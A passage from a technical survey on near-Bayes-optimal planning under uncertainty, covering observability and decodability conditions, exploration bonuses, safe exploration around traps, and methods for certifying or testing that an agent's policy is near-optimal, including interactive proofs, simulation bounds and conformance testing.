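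However, the reply depends on which policies count as available. The driver's best reward is 1 without a coin, $\frac43$ with one, and 4 with a clock or a second memory state. If only the agent's own policy counts as available, every agent is optimal. The limits must therefore come from facts about the machine, not from whatever makes its behaviour look best. Another approach is to subtract a penalty for resources from the reward instead of fixing a limit. The driver should then use a second memory state if its penalty is less than $\frac83$ per trip.

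The standard also limits only memory, but real agents have limited computing time too. A designer with plenty of time might find the best small controller and install it, but an agent that has to find that controller itself faces an NP-hard problem. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the causal test might be a better standard for some purposes because it is easier to meet. In their example, though, an agent can meet it by stopping at once and earning nothing.

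A small memory may not suit even an agent with little time to plan, since extra memory states usually helped the search heuristics that Lusena and colleagues tested. Research on bounded optimality accounts for computing time by comparing whole programs instead of policies.

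## Conditions that make near-optimal planning feasible

Planning becomes easier under certain assumptions about the environment or the prior, for example that every observation carries some information about the hidden state. Several of these assumptions also guarantee that a short memory is enough. Restricting an agent's memory alone doesn't make planning easy. In the clause example, a memoryless policy is Bayes-optimal, but finding it is still NP-hard.

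### Informative observations

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that different beliefs always lead to different predictions about the next observation. If the hidden state has distribution $b$, let $O^\top b$ be the resulting distribution of the observation. A POMDP is observable with constant $\kappa>0$ if every two distributions $b$ and $b'$ satisfy

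$$\|O^\top b-O^\top b'\|_1\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|b-b'\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. For a sensor that distinguishes two states and is right 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.6. If one agent gives the first state probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, they expect the first reading with probabilities 0.74 and 0.5. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24 but doesn't vanish.

The condition doesn't restrict how actions change the hidden state. This is useful because designers often can't change a system's dynamics but may be able to add better sensors.

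If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an algorithm can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward in time

$$H\,(|A||Z|)^{\,C\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For a fixed $\kappa$ this is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Such functions grow faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For $n=1{,}000$, for example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

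The theorem applies only to approximate planning. A POMDP that reveals its exact state with probability $\frac12$ at every step is observable with $\kappa\ge\frac12$. Near-optimal planning in such a POMDP therefore takes quasipolynomial time, although exact planning is PSPACE-hard.

### Why a short window is enough

Consider two agents that start with different beliefs $b$ and $b'$ and then see the same observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b')=\sum_s b(s)\log\frac{b(s)}{b'(s)}$, measures how far apart they are. Moving the hidden state can't increase it. If $b$ is the correct belief, and $b_z$ and $b'_z$ are the beliefs after observation $z$, then on average an observation changes it as follows:

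$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_z\,\|\,b'_z)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b')-\mathrm{KL}(O^\top b\,\|\,O^\top b').$$

On average, each observation reduces the divergence between the two agents' beliefs by the divergence between their predictions of that observation. Observability guarantees that these predictions differ whenever the beliefs do, so the beliefs tend to converge. A single surprising observation can still move them further apart. If the agents give the first state probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, and the 80% accurate sensor then indicates the second state, their probabilities become 0.96 and 0.69.

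This argument alone gives slow convergence, with each halving of the divergence taking about twice as many steps as the last. That is too slow for planning, because small errors add up over the episode and the necessary window would be longer than the episode. Golowich and colleagues prove that convergence is exponential. One of their proofs tracks the square root of the divergence. If the divergence varies widely from one observation to another, the average of its square root falls, and if it varies little, the predictions must differ by more than the simple argument assumes.

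Suppose that an agent keeps only its last $t$ actions and observations, and computes a belief from them by starting with a uniform distribution. The expected distance between this belief and the exact one is at most roughly $(1-\kappa^4)^t\,|S|$. The agent can discard older data even when they are informative, for example when the hidden state never changes, because recent observations are enough to reach almost the same belief.

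The planner can therefore run dynamic programming over windows of the last $L$ actions and observations instead of over beliefs. A window nearly determines the belief, so the planner can treat it as a visible state. For each possible window, it computes the approximate belief and the best next action. The result is a time-dependent controller with at most about $(|A||Z|)^L$ memory states, where $L$ is proportional to $\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4$. The controller only has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the unrestricted optimum, so the planner doesn't have to find the best controller of that size. Without observability, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a description of even quasipolynomial size, under a standard complexity assumption.

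The guarantee is far from practical. For 100 states, 50 steps, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\kappa=\frac12$, the expression for $L$ gives 184 steps if its constant is 1, more than three times the length of the episode.

### The matching lower bound

Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can be much faster if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely used conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP and implies that deciding whether a Boolean formula with $n$ variables and at most three literals per clause is satisfiable takes time exponential in $n$.

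The proof adds a noisy sensor to the clause game. In each round, the environment draws a clause and the agent sets the variables in blocks of $\sqrt{\kappa n}$, which takes $\sqrt{n/\kappa}$ steps. At each step, the sensor shows the entire hidden state, including the clause, with probability $\kappa$, and a random state otherwise.

In each round, with probability at least $e^{-2\sqrt{\kappa n}}$, the sensor never shows the true state and the agent has to choose without seeing it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent fails such a round with probability at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. About $e^{2\sqrt{\kappa n}}$ rounds, times a polynomial factor, are enough to make at least one failure likely. The best value is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most $\frac12$ otherwise.

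Let $K$ be the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. Up to a polynomial factor, $K$ is about $e^{2\sqrt{\kappa n}}$, so $(\log K)^2/\kappa$ is about $4n$. An algorithm whose running time is $K$ raised to an exponent that grows more slowly than $(\log K)/\kappa$ would therefore decide satisfiability in subexponential time.

For a fixed $\kappa$, the exponents in the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the algorithm's exponent contains $1/\kappa^4$, while the lower bound's contains only $1/\kappa$. Golowich and colleagues also give a POMDP where the beliefs converge no faster than $e^{-16\kappa^2t}$, so their convergence argument needs windows at least proportional to $1/\kappa^2$.

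The original clause example isn't observable for any $\kappa>0$. The agent sees how many variables it has set and whether the flag is on, but two hidden states that agree on these and differ in the clause always produce the same observation. No prior over two or more environments with visible states is observable either, because observability requires at least as many observations as hidden states, and a prior over $n$ such environments has $n$ hidden states for each observation.

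### Guessing the state from one observation

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is decodable with constant $\rho$ if some rule for guessing the hidden state from the current observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is.

A small example separates the two conditions. Each of four hidden states shows one of two numbers at random:

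- state $a$ shows 1 or 2;
- state $b$ shows 3 or 4;
- state $c$ shows 1 or 3;
- state $d$ shows 2 or 4.

An agent that is evenly split between $a$ and $b$ considers all four numbers equally likely, and so does one that is evenly split between $c$ and $d$. The POMDP is therefore not observable, although any two states have clearly different observation distributions. But only two states can produce each number, so a random guess between them is right half the time, and $\rho=\frac12$.

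To plan, Dobson and colleagues attach such a guess to every observation. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certain to be right, and once the agent knows the state at some time, nothing earlier matters. The agent can't tell which guesses were right, so it maintains a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct identification occurred. This distribution, rounded to a grid, and the last

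$$L=\frac{2}{\rho}\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps determine its approximate belief. In an episode of 1,000 steps with $\rho=\frac12$, a window of 61 steps is enough to come within 1 of the optimal total reward. However, with two actions and the four states and numbers above, there are more than $10^{90}$ possible windows.

The running time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed $\rho$. Observability with constant $\kappa$ implies decodability with $\rho$ at least proportional to $\kappa^2$, so this result covers the earlier one. The exponent in the running time then contains $1/\kappa^2$ instead of $1/\kappa^4$, but the base is larger. The method also works when beliefs converge slowly, because the distribution over identification times carries information from before the window.

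Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best guessing rule and the largest possible $\rho$ in polynomial time, while computing the largest possible $\kappa$ is NP-hard.

Near-optimal planning can be hard even when every two states have different observation distributions. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a larger version of the four-state pattern, in which two hidden states represent each clause and the average of their observation distributions is the same for every clause. As the formula grows, $\rho$ goes to zero.

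The clause example fails in a similar way. With $m$ clauses, each observation fits $m$ hidden states, so $\rho=1/m$. The theorem still gives quasipolynomial planning for a fixed number of clauses, but the exponent grows in proportion to $m$.

### Hypotheses that the agent can tell apart

When the agent can see the state but doesn't know which environment it is in, it learns about the environment from how the state changes. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) call a list of MDPs strongly separated if, for every state and action, any two of them differ by at least $\delta$ in the probability they assign to some set of next states.

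After $t$ transitions, the most probable of $n$ hypotheses is wrong with probability at most $n\,e^{-\delta^2t/2}$. With ten hypotheses and $\delta=\frac12$, this bound falls below 1% after 56 transitions.

The planner considers every possible history up to that point. After that, it adopts the most probable hypothesis and follows the optimal policy for it. The agent then only needs to remember which hypothesis it adopted and what time it is. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, when the total reward is at most 1, planning takes time

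$$(|S||A|)^{2\delta^{-2}\log(n/\varepsilon)}$$

multiplied by a polynomial. Because the planner compares all ways of acting while the agent is still learning, the guarantee covers traps. Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound under the exponential time hypothesis. They also show that an algorithm whose running time was polynomial in every parameter, including $1/\delta$ and $1/\varepsilon$, would imply P = NP.

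A weaker form of the condition requires only that the hypotheses be distinguishable when the agent follows some optimal policy. The clause example violates both forms. Setting a variable that appears in neither of two clauses has the same effect under both hypotheses, so $\delta=0$. Once the flag is on, all the remaining hypotheses behave identically from then on, so even an agent following an optimal policy may never learn which clause it faced.

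### The information horizon

*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, by Dilip Arumugam and Satinder Singh, starts from a stricter requirement, that the problem have a finite information horizon. A policy's information horizon is the first step by which the agent is certain of the true hypothesis, whatever happens along the way. The problem's information horizon $I$ is the largest of these values over all policies, so it is infinite if even one policy can leave the agent uncertain forever.

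After step $I$, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The planner can solve each hypothesis separately, and it only has to track beliefs during the first $I$ steps. Let $X$ be the set of all pairs of a visible state and a belief, with beliefs restricted to a finite grid. Planning over all $H$ steps takes time proportional to $n|S||A||X|H$, whereas using the information horizon reduces this to

$$n|S||A|\,\big(|X|\,I+|S|(H-I)\big).$$

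With 100 states, a million pairs, 1,000 steps and $I=10$, the second method is about a hundred times faster. But $|X|$ grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses, and Arumugam and Singh call the exact algorithm computationally intractable.

The requirement of certainty is also strict. The technician's information horizon is infinite because no number of 80%-reliable tests can rule out either fault. Arumugam and Singh relax this requirement by replacing each belief with the nearest point on a coarser grid, which includes the points of complete certainty. An agent that is almost certain then counts as certain, which can make an infinite information horizon finite.

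If no belief moves by more than $\delta$, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the resulting policy loses at most $4\delta(H-1)H^2$ over $H$ steps. For ten steps and a loss of at most 0.1, $\delta$ has to be about 0.000028. Covering the beliefs this finely takes about 18,000 points for two hypotheses and more than 200 million for three. The planner must also know the information horizon in advance, and Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that a designer seldom will.

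The clause example has an infinite information horizon. In the eight-clause formula, if an agent sets $x$ to true and sees the flag turn on, four clauses are still possible, and nothing that happens later distinguishes them. A finite horizon wouldn't be enough to make planning feasible, because it also has to be short compared with the problem's size. If the environment revealed the clause after the last variable, the agent would always become certain, but only after making every choice that mattered.

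### Near-Bayesian exploration

In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) obtain a polynomial-time method by weakening the guarantee. Their agent sees the state but doesn't know the transition probabilities. Its prior treats each state-action pair separately and is expressed as counts, as if the agent had already tried each pair a few times.

At every step, the agent computes the average transition probabilities under its current belief and plans as though they were exact. This leaves an ordinary MDP, but it ignores the value of learning. To compensate, the agent adds a bonus of

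$$\frac{2H^2}{1+N(s,a)}$$

to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of tries so far, including those that represent the prior. One more try changes the average probabilities by at most $2/(1+N)$ in total, and a change in probabilities matters less as it gets smaller. The bonus is therefore large enough to cover anything that the Bayes-optimal policy could gain by learning, and it fades as the agent gains experience.

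With high probability, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about $|S||A|H^6/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Even with 10 states, 2 actions, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $|S||A|H^6/\varepsilon^2$ is 20 million. The steps on which the agent falls short can occur at any time.

"Near-Bayesian" here means close to the policy that is Bayes-optimal for the next $H$ steps, given the agent's current state and belief. A near-Bayesian agent may never find the best policy for its true environment. For example, if one option gives a known reward and another gives a random reward with a slightly higher average, the agent may abandon the better option for good after a few unlucky tries. Kolter and Ng prove that for any algorithm whose bonus shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, there is an environment where it fails in this way with probability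 above 0.15. The Bayes-optimal policy can fail too, because more exploration may not increase its expected total reward over $H$ steps.

The guarantee doesn't cover traps because, like the convergence result for posterior sampling, it makes its comparison from the agent's current situation. The step that led into a trap counts as only one of the permitted exceptions. The bonus can even lead an agent into a trap, since with $H=10$ and a count of 1 it is 100, ten times the most the agent could actually earn in ten steps.

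The clause example violates the assumption about the prior because the effect of setting one variable is evidence about the effects of setting the others.

*EUBRL* (2025) also holds the belief fixed while it plans, on the grounds that full Bayesian planning is typically intractable.

### Short lists of environments

For some problems, a planner can compute a nearly Bayes-optimal policy directly, and this policy can perform better than exploration bonuses. Brunskill (2012), in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, tested this on a version of the Wumpus world, a grid where an agent hunts a monster and can die by meeting it or by falling into a pit. The monster and the pits could be arranged in 3,840 ways.

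Brunskill treated the list as a POMDP and used a standard solver to find a policy within 0.001 of the optimum. The policy scored 0.656 on average, compared with 0.478 for a method that adds a bonus for uncertain actions. Death is a state the agent can't leave, and the bonus doesn't depend on how much exploring might harm the agent.

The listed environments may themselves come from noisy data. Brunskill bounds the loss from the resulting errors, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. Brunskill also reports good preliminary results on a machine-maintenance problem.

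Brunskill claims only that planning is feasible in some domains with a finite list. A finite list doesn't guarantee feasibility, since the clause example has one and planning in it becomes hard as the list grows.

### The expanding safety envelope

Some traps are avoidable because the agent can learn about them from a safe distance. Suppose a closed door leads either to a pit or to a well-paid job, and a window shows what lies behind the door. The agent can look through the window first and open the door only if it leads to the job.

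Kosoy's expanding safety envelope is a proposed method for finding such opportunities. Each hypothesis comes with a list of approved actions for every state. Every approved action must be safe under that hypothesis, meaning it doesn't lower the best long-run average reward still available. In every state, at least one approved action must also be optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

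1. Find the actions that every remaining hypothesis lists as approved. In the room, these are staying and looking through the window.
2. Let the agent choose among them at random. If it can reach a state where no action is on every list, the method fails.
3. Wait until the agent has settled into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. It then learns the transition probabilities of the actions it takes there.
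4. Discard the hypotheses that disagree with these probabilities. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be on every remaining list. If the view shows a workplace, opening the door becomes an approved action.
5. Repeat with the larger set of actions until the agent knows enough to act optimally or the set stops growing.

If the room had no window, the agent would stay forever. It would be safe, but it would never find out about the job.

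When the states, actions and hypotheses are listed explicitly, a planner can check in polynomial time whether this method will succeed. Under any one hypothesis, an agent that chooses at random from a fixed set of actions follows a Markov chain, which settles into one of several non-overlapping sets of states. There can't be more of these sets than states. Kosoy argues briefly that the planner can treat the sets as non-overlapping in later rounds too, so the number of cases it must track stays small.

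By contrast, deciding whether any policy can learn safely is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, the method must therefore fail on some priors that an agent could learn safely. One example comes from a formula with the clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$". An agent that gives the variables different values always succeeds. But in the state where $x$ is set and the flag is off, the first clause requires $y$ to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no action is on both lists. The agent could work out which clause it faces from the value it gave $x$, but the method doesn't update until the agent has settled down.

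Updating after every step wouldn't help with the eight-clause formula either. If the flag is still off when the agent reaches $z$, two clauses remain, and they require opposite values of $z$. The example therefore violates the condition at this last variable, where the agent must choose irreversibly before it has the evidence to choose safely.

Much of the proposal is still open. Kosoy asks what regret bounds hold for priors on which the method succeeds. When the method fails on the full prior, Kosoy asks whether a planner can find the most probable set of hypotheses on which the method works. Kosoy speculates that finding this set may be infeasible, but that an efficient algorithm could find one nearly as probable. Kosoy also suggests that how close the algorithm can get may depend on the unique games conjecture, an unproved assumption about how hard some problems are to approximate.

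Another conjecture is that treating severe but reversible mistakes like traps might give better regret bounds. Most known bounds depend on the worst such mistake an agent could make, even if the agent could easily avoid it. The agent would be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss, whereas exploration bonuses make it optimistic about both.

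## Checking whether an agent is near the ideal

Methods that guarantee near-optimal planning work only under special conditions, so many agents come with no guarantee and have to be checked afterwards. An evaluator can ask how much reward the agent's policy earns, whether another policy of the same kind would earn more, or how far the policy falls short of the Bayes-optimal one. The first question is easy to answer if the agent is a finite-state controller. The other two are much harder because they depend on all the other policies the agent could have followed.

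### What a given controller earns

Let $V(q,s)$ be the discounted reward that a controller can expect when its memory state is $q$, the environment's state is $s$ and the next observation is about to arrive. Then

$$V(q,s)=\sum_z O(s,z)\sum_a \alpha(a\mid q,z)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{q'}\eta(q'\mid q,z)\,V(q',s')\Big].$$

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown for each pair of memory state and environment state. Meuleau and colleagues write it in matrix form and point out that it has exactly one solution when $\gamma<1$.

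If the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, the system of equations splits into one smaller system per hypothesis, because the true hypothesis never changes during a run. With 10 environment states, 4 memory states and 5 hypotheses, there are five systems of 40 unknowns instead of one system of 200. The standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, so solving the five smaller systems is about 25 times faster. The controller's value is the average of the five results, weighted by the prior.

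For example, take the technician who pays 0.1 per test and repairs a fault once it leads by three readings. Suppose that the true fault is A, and let $V_d$ be the expected further reward when A leads by $d$ readings. The five memory states give the equations

$$V_d=-0.1+0.8\,V_{d+1}+0.2\,V_{d-1}\qquad(d=-2,\ldots,2),$$

with $V_3=10$ for the right repair and $V_{-3}=0$ for the wrong one. There is no discounting, but the solution is still unique because the job is certain to end. From $d=-2$ to $d=2$, the values are 6.92, 8.77, 9.36, 9.63 and 9.83. The technician starts at $d=0$, and fault B gives the same result by symmetry, so the policy earns 9.36.

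A policy written as an arbitrary program is harder to evaluate. Suppose the environment shows the agent $n$ random bits, and the agent's program presses a button, earning a reward of 1, if the bits satisfy a formula. The program is short and fast, but its exact value is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. Counting satisfying assignments is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting the short proofs for an instance of an NP problem, and is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Writing the policy as a controller wouldn't help in general, since the controller might need exponentially many memory states. If the program has no time limit, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will ever choose an action.

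### Proving that no policy earns more

Finding a better policy is enough to show that a policy isn't optimal, but proving that it is optimal requires ruling out every alternative. This amounts to proving that the answer to the value problem is "no" for every threshold above the policy's value. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. Most researchers believe that it differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have such proofs for only one of the two answers.

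Checking optimality is coNP-hard even for deterministic hypotheses. We can show this by adding a safe action at the start of the clause example with $m$ clauses. This action gives a reward of $1-1/m$ per step forever, whichever clause is the real one. The best assignment yields 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most $1-1/m$ otherwise, so the safe action is optimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

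Checking remains hard even if we allow small errors. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.879 instead. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas for which this action is optimal from satisfiable ones, for which it is 0.121 below the optimum. Unless NP = coNP, no system of short proofs can certify every optimal policy as being within 0.12 of the optimum.

Without the safe action, a policy whose assignment satisfies every clause is optimal, because it earns 1 under every hypothesis and no policy can earn more. A policy that satisfies seven of eight clauses is optimal only if the formula is unsatisfiable, which needs a separate proof. For the eight-clause formula with three variables, one can try all eight assignments. With 100 variables there are too many assignments to try, and there may be no shorter proof. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for some unsatisfiable formulas,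 every proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long in resolution, the proof system behind most modern satisfiability solvers.

Comparing the policy only with controllers of the same size doesn't help here, because a memoryless policy is already Bayes-optimal in the clause example. But if the class of controllers is small, one can evaluate all of them.

Some optimal policies also have a short proof of optimality because the agent can reach few beliefs. The technician with cheap tests has to decide only whether to test or repair at each lead:

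- With no lead, testing is worth 9.36 and guessing 5. With a lead of one, the values are 9.46 and 8, and with a lead of two, 9.66 and 9.41.
- With a lead of three, repairing is worth 9.85 and testing once more 9.80.
- With a longer lead, repairing is worth at least 9.96, so another test costs 0.1 to gain at most 0.04.

The policy makes the better choice at every lead, so by Bellman's principle it is optimal.

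With an infinite horizon, a policy can be optimal without being provably optimal. In the planning problems built from Post's correspondence problem, stopping at once is optimal exactly when the correspondence problem has no solution. If a sound proof system could prove this policy optimal whenever it was, a program could decide every correspondence problem by searching for a proof and a solution at the same time, since one of the searches would always succeed. Post's correspondence problem is undecidable, so no such proof system exists.

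### Upper bounds from easier problems

One can show that a policy is near-optimal, without proving it optimal, by finding an upper bound on the value of any policy. If the bound is $U$ and the policy has value $V$, the policy is at most $U-V$ below the optimum. The usual way to get a bound is to relax the problem by giving the agent more information, which never lowers the best achievable value.

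Meuleau and colleagues compute the bound for their branch-and-bound search by letting the agent see the hidden state. If the hypotheses are MDPs with visible states, the agent then knows which hypothesis is true, and the gap $U-V$ is the policy's Bayesian regret. Low regret therefore proves that a policy is nearly Bayes-optimal, but high regret does not prove that it is far from optimal, because even the best policy may lose reward by not knowing which hypothesis is true.

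One can tighten the bound by revealing the hidden state later. When each test costs the technician 1, the policy of testing once and then repairing the indicated fault earns 7. The bound depends on when the technician learns the true fault:

| Actions before the fault is revealed | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 |

With a delay of four actions, the gap is zero, which proves the policy is optimal. A longer delay takes more computation because the planner must consider every history up to the revelation. Planners such as SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver, raise a lower bound and reduce an upper bound together until the gap between them is small enough.

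In the clause example, revealing the real clause later does not tighten the bound unless the revelation comes after the agent's last choice. If the agent learns which of the formula's eight clauses is real just before it sets the last variable, it can still make that clause true, so the bound stays at 1. If the revelation comes after the last choice, computing the bound means solving the original problem.

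### Checking with an untrusted prover

A checker that is too weak to find the optimal value can still verify a claim about it by questioning a more powerful machine. In an interactive proof, a verifier with polynomial time and access to random numbers exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. If the claim is true, an honest prover can always convince the verifier. If the claim is false, any prover has at most a tiny probability of convincing the verifier.

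Adi Shamir proved that the claims a verifier can check through an interactive proof are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The finite-horizon value problem and its complement are both in PSPACE, so a prover can convince the verifier that no policy earns more than a given amount. If the verifier has already computed a controller's value $V$, a proof that no policy earns more than $V+\varepsilon$ certifies that the controller is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy.

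Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the main technique around 1990. It checks a claim about how many assignments satisfy a formula. For example, three assignments satisfy "$x$ or $y$". The polynomial $x+y-xy$ is 1 when this formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that the polynomial's values at the four possible assignments add up to 3.

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over $y=0$ and $y=1$ but leaves $x$ open, and sends the result, $g(x)=x+1$. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=3$.
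2. The verifier picks a random number for $x$, say 5. The prover now has to show that the sum over $y$ is $g(5)=6$. It sends $h(y)=5-4y$, and the verifier checks that $h(0)+h(1)=6$.
3. The verifier picks a random number for $y$, say 7, and evaluates the original polynomial at $x=5$ and $y=7$. The result is $-23$, which matches $h(7)$.

If the prover falsely claims that there are four satisfying assignments, it has to send a line other than $x+1$ in the first step, because $x+1$ fails the check. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random choice of $x$ almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. In the last step, the verifier can detect the false claim itself.

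Suppose a policy satisfies 429 of the 430 clauses of a formula with 100 variables. The policy is optimal if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignments, and this method can check in 100 rounds that there are none. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than $2^{100}$, a dishonest prover succeeds with probability below one in $10^{25}$. Shamir extended the method to quantified formulas, and so to planning with observations.

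With this method, the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, but someone still has to build a prover that can solve the hard problem. The verifier also needs an explicit description of the environments and the prior.

### Checking by simulation

Often one can only run a policy in a simulator and average its rewards. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 738 independent runs are enough to estimate one policy's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For a class of $M$ policies, all the estimates are this accurate at once if each policy gets

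$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $1-\delta$ the confidence. With two actions and two observations, there are 46,656 deterministic controllers with three memory states, and each needs about 2,900 runs. The policy with the highest average is then within 0.1 of the best in the class. For the 16.8 million controllers with four memory states, about 4,100 runs each are enough. The number of runs per controller grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, but the total still grows slightly faster than the class itself.

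Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (1999), show how to use the same simulated experience to evaluate every policy. Two policies may soon choose different actions, so a run of one provides little evidence about the other. The researchers therefore simulate both actions at every point, which produces a tree with one random outcome for each sequence of actions. Any deterministic policy follows a single path through the tree, and the reward along that path is a fair sample of the policy's value. Because the trees can be reused, about 2,900 of them are enough for all 46,656 controllers.

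The trees grow exponentially with the horizon. For a horizon of 10 steps, they require about 6 million simulated steps, compared with 1.3 billion for separate runs. For a horizon of 20, they require 6 billion, compared with 2.7 billion. Kearns and colleagues suggest building each branch only when some policy reaches it, which helps when the search examines few policies.

The bounds also cover infinite classes of policies, where the number of trees needed grows with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This dimension is the size of the largest set of histories on which policies in the class can produce every combination of the two actions. For memoryless policies that compare a weighted sum of their observations with a threshold, it equals the number of adjustable parameters. None of the bounds depends on the number of hidden states.

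*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013, first presented in 2000) avoids the exponential trees by drawing all the random numbers in advance. Each scenario consists of a starting state and one random number per step, which the simulator uses to determine what happens after that step's action. Every deterministic policy then has one fixed outcome in each scenario. With 2,900 scenarios of 20 steps each, 58,000 random numbers are enough to evaluate the whole policy class. The method requires a simulator whose randomness the user can control.

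Sampling reduces the amount of data, but it doesn't make the best policy easy to find. A list of 2,900 scenarios amounts to a uniform prior over 2,900 deterministic environments, and finding the best policy for this kind of prior is NP-hard in general.

Simulation is also much less useful for comparing a policy with the unrestricted optimum. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of 20, a deterministic policy has about 2.1 million entries, so the same formula requires about 290 million trees.

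Testing may also miss rare disasters. An agent may complete 2,900 runs without a disaster and still have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of one per run. If the worst possible loss is 100 times larger, Hoeffding's bound requires 10,000 times as many runs for the same absolute error.

### Testing a black box

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the agent behaves exactly like a known controller. The tester can't look inside the agent, but can restart it, feed it any observations and record its actions.

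Edward Moore showed in 1956 how hard this can be, using machines that work like combination locks. Such an agent takes action 1 after a secret sequence of $n$ binary observations, and action 0 otherwise. It needs only $n$ memory states, to count how many digits of the combination it has seen. Each observation in a test completes at most one possible combination, so a tester may need $2^n$ observations to find the right one, even if the tester knows the agent has $n$ memory states. At a million observations per second, this takes about two weeks for $n=40$ and more than 36,000 years for $n=60$.

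If the number of memory states has no known limit, no finite set of tests is enough, because an agent might behave correctly in every test and differently after the longest one ends. Lee and Yannakakis make this point in *Conformance Testing*, as do Vaandrager and Melse (2024) in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*.

Testing becomes feasible if the agent has no more memory states than the controller it is supposed to match. Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed a method for this case, usually called Chow's method or the W-method. It assumes that the tester can reliably reset the agent. For every rule in the controller's table, the tester resets the agent, brings it to the rule's memory state, gives it the rule's observation, and uses further observations to check which memory state it has moved to.

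For example, suppose that an agent should always name the colour it saw one step earlier, and say "red" at the first step. The correct controller has two memory states, and a single further observation reveals which one it is in. Three tests are enough:

- red, red;
- green, red, red;
- green, green, red.

Any agent with at most two memory states that passes all three tests is correct. But a faulty agent with three memory states can also pass them. For instance, it might treat a third green in a row as red, an error that only appears one step later.

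According to Lee and Yannakakis, the total length of the tests is at most proportional to $pn^3$ for $n$ memory states and $p$ observations, and no method can do better in general. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) reports that the number of tests is of order $n^2p^{e+1}$ if the agent may have $e$ extra memory states. With $n = 10$ and $p = 2$, this is 200 for $e = 0$, about 200,000 for $e = 10$ and more than 200 billion for $e = 30$. Vaandrager and Melse argue that a small bound on $e$ is rarely realistic, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states.

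Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption. The tester lists one short observation sequence for each memory state of the correct controller, and assumes that every memory state of the real agent can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most $k$ more observations. For ten memory states, two observations and $k=5$, the real agent may then have as many as 351 memory states. They prove that Chow's method, with tests designed for only five extra states, catches every faulty agent of this kind, and give counterexamples showing that three other well-known methods can miss some. A combination lock violates the assumption unless $k$ is large, because its last memory state can be reached only through a long, specific sequence.

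Two agents can behave differently and still have almost the same value. If observations are random bits, a lock with a 40-bit combination opens with probability below one in a billion over 1,000 steps, so its effect on expected reward is negligible unless a great deal of reward depends on the action it unlocks. Simulation under the prior will almost certainly never reveal the lock, but it still gives a good estimate of the agent's value. That estimate is unreliable if the real environment produces the combination more often than the prior predicts.

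High reward in tests is also little evidence of how an agent works inside. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, notes that in any finite environment a large enough lookup table comes arbitrarily close to optimal. The post therefore considers a growing sequence of environments and goals, in which a lookup table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on one default action. An agent can't be a lookup table if its total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action. If such an agent is a finite-state machine, it must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions. The post acknowledges that this is far from showing that the machine has a model of the world or searches for plans.

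### Controllers extracted from neural networks

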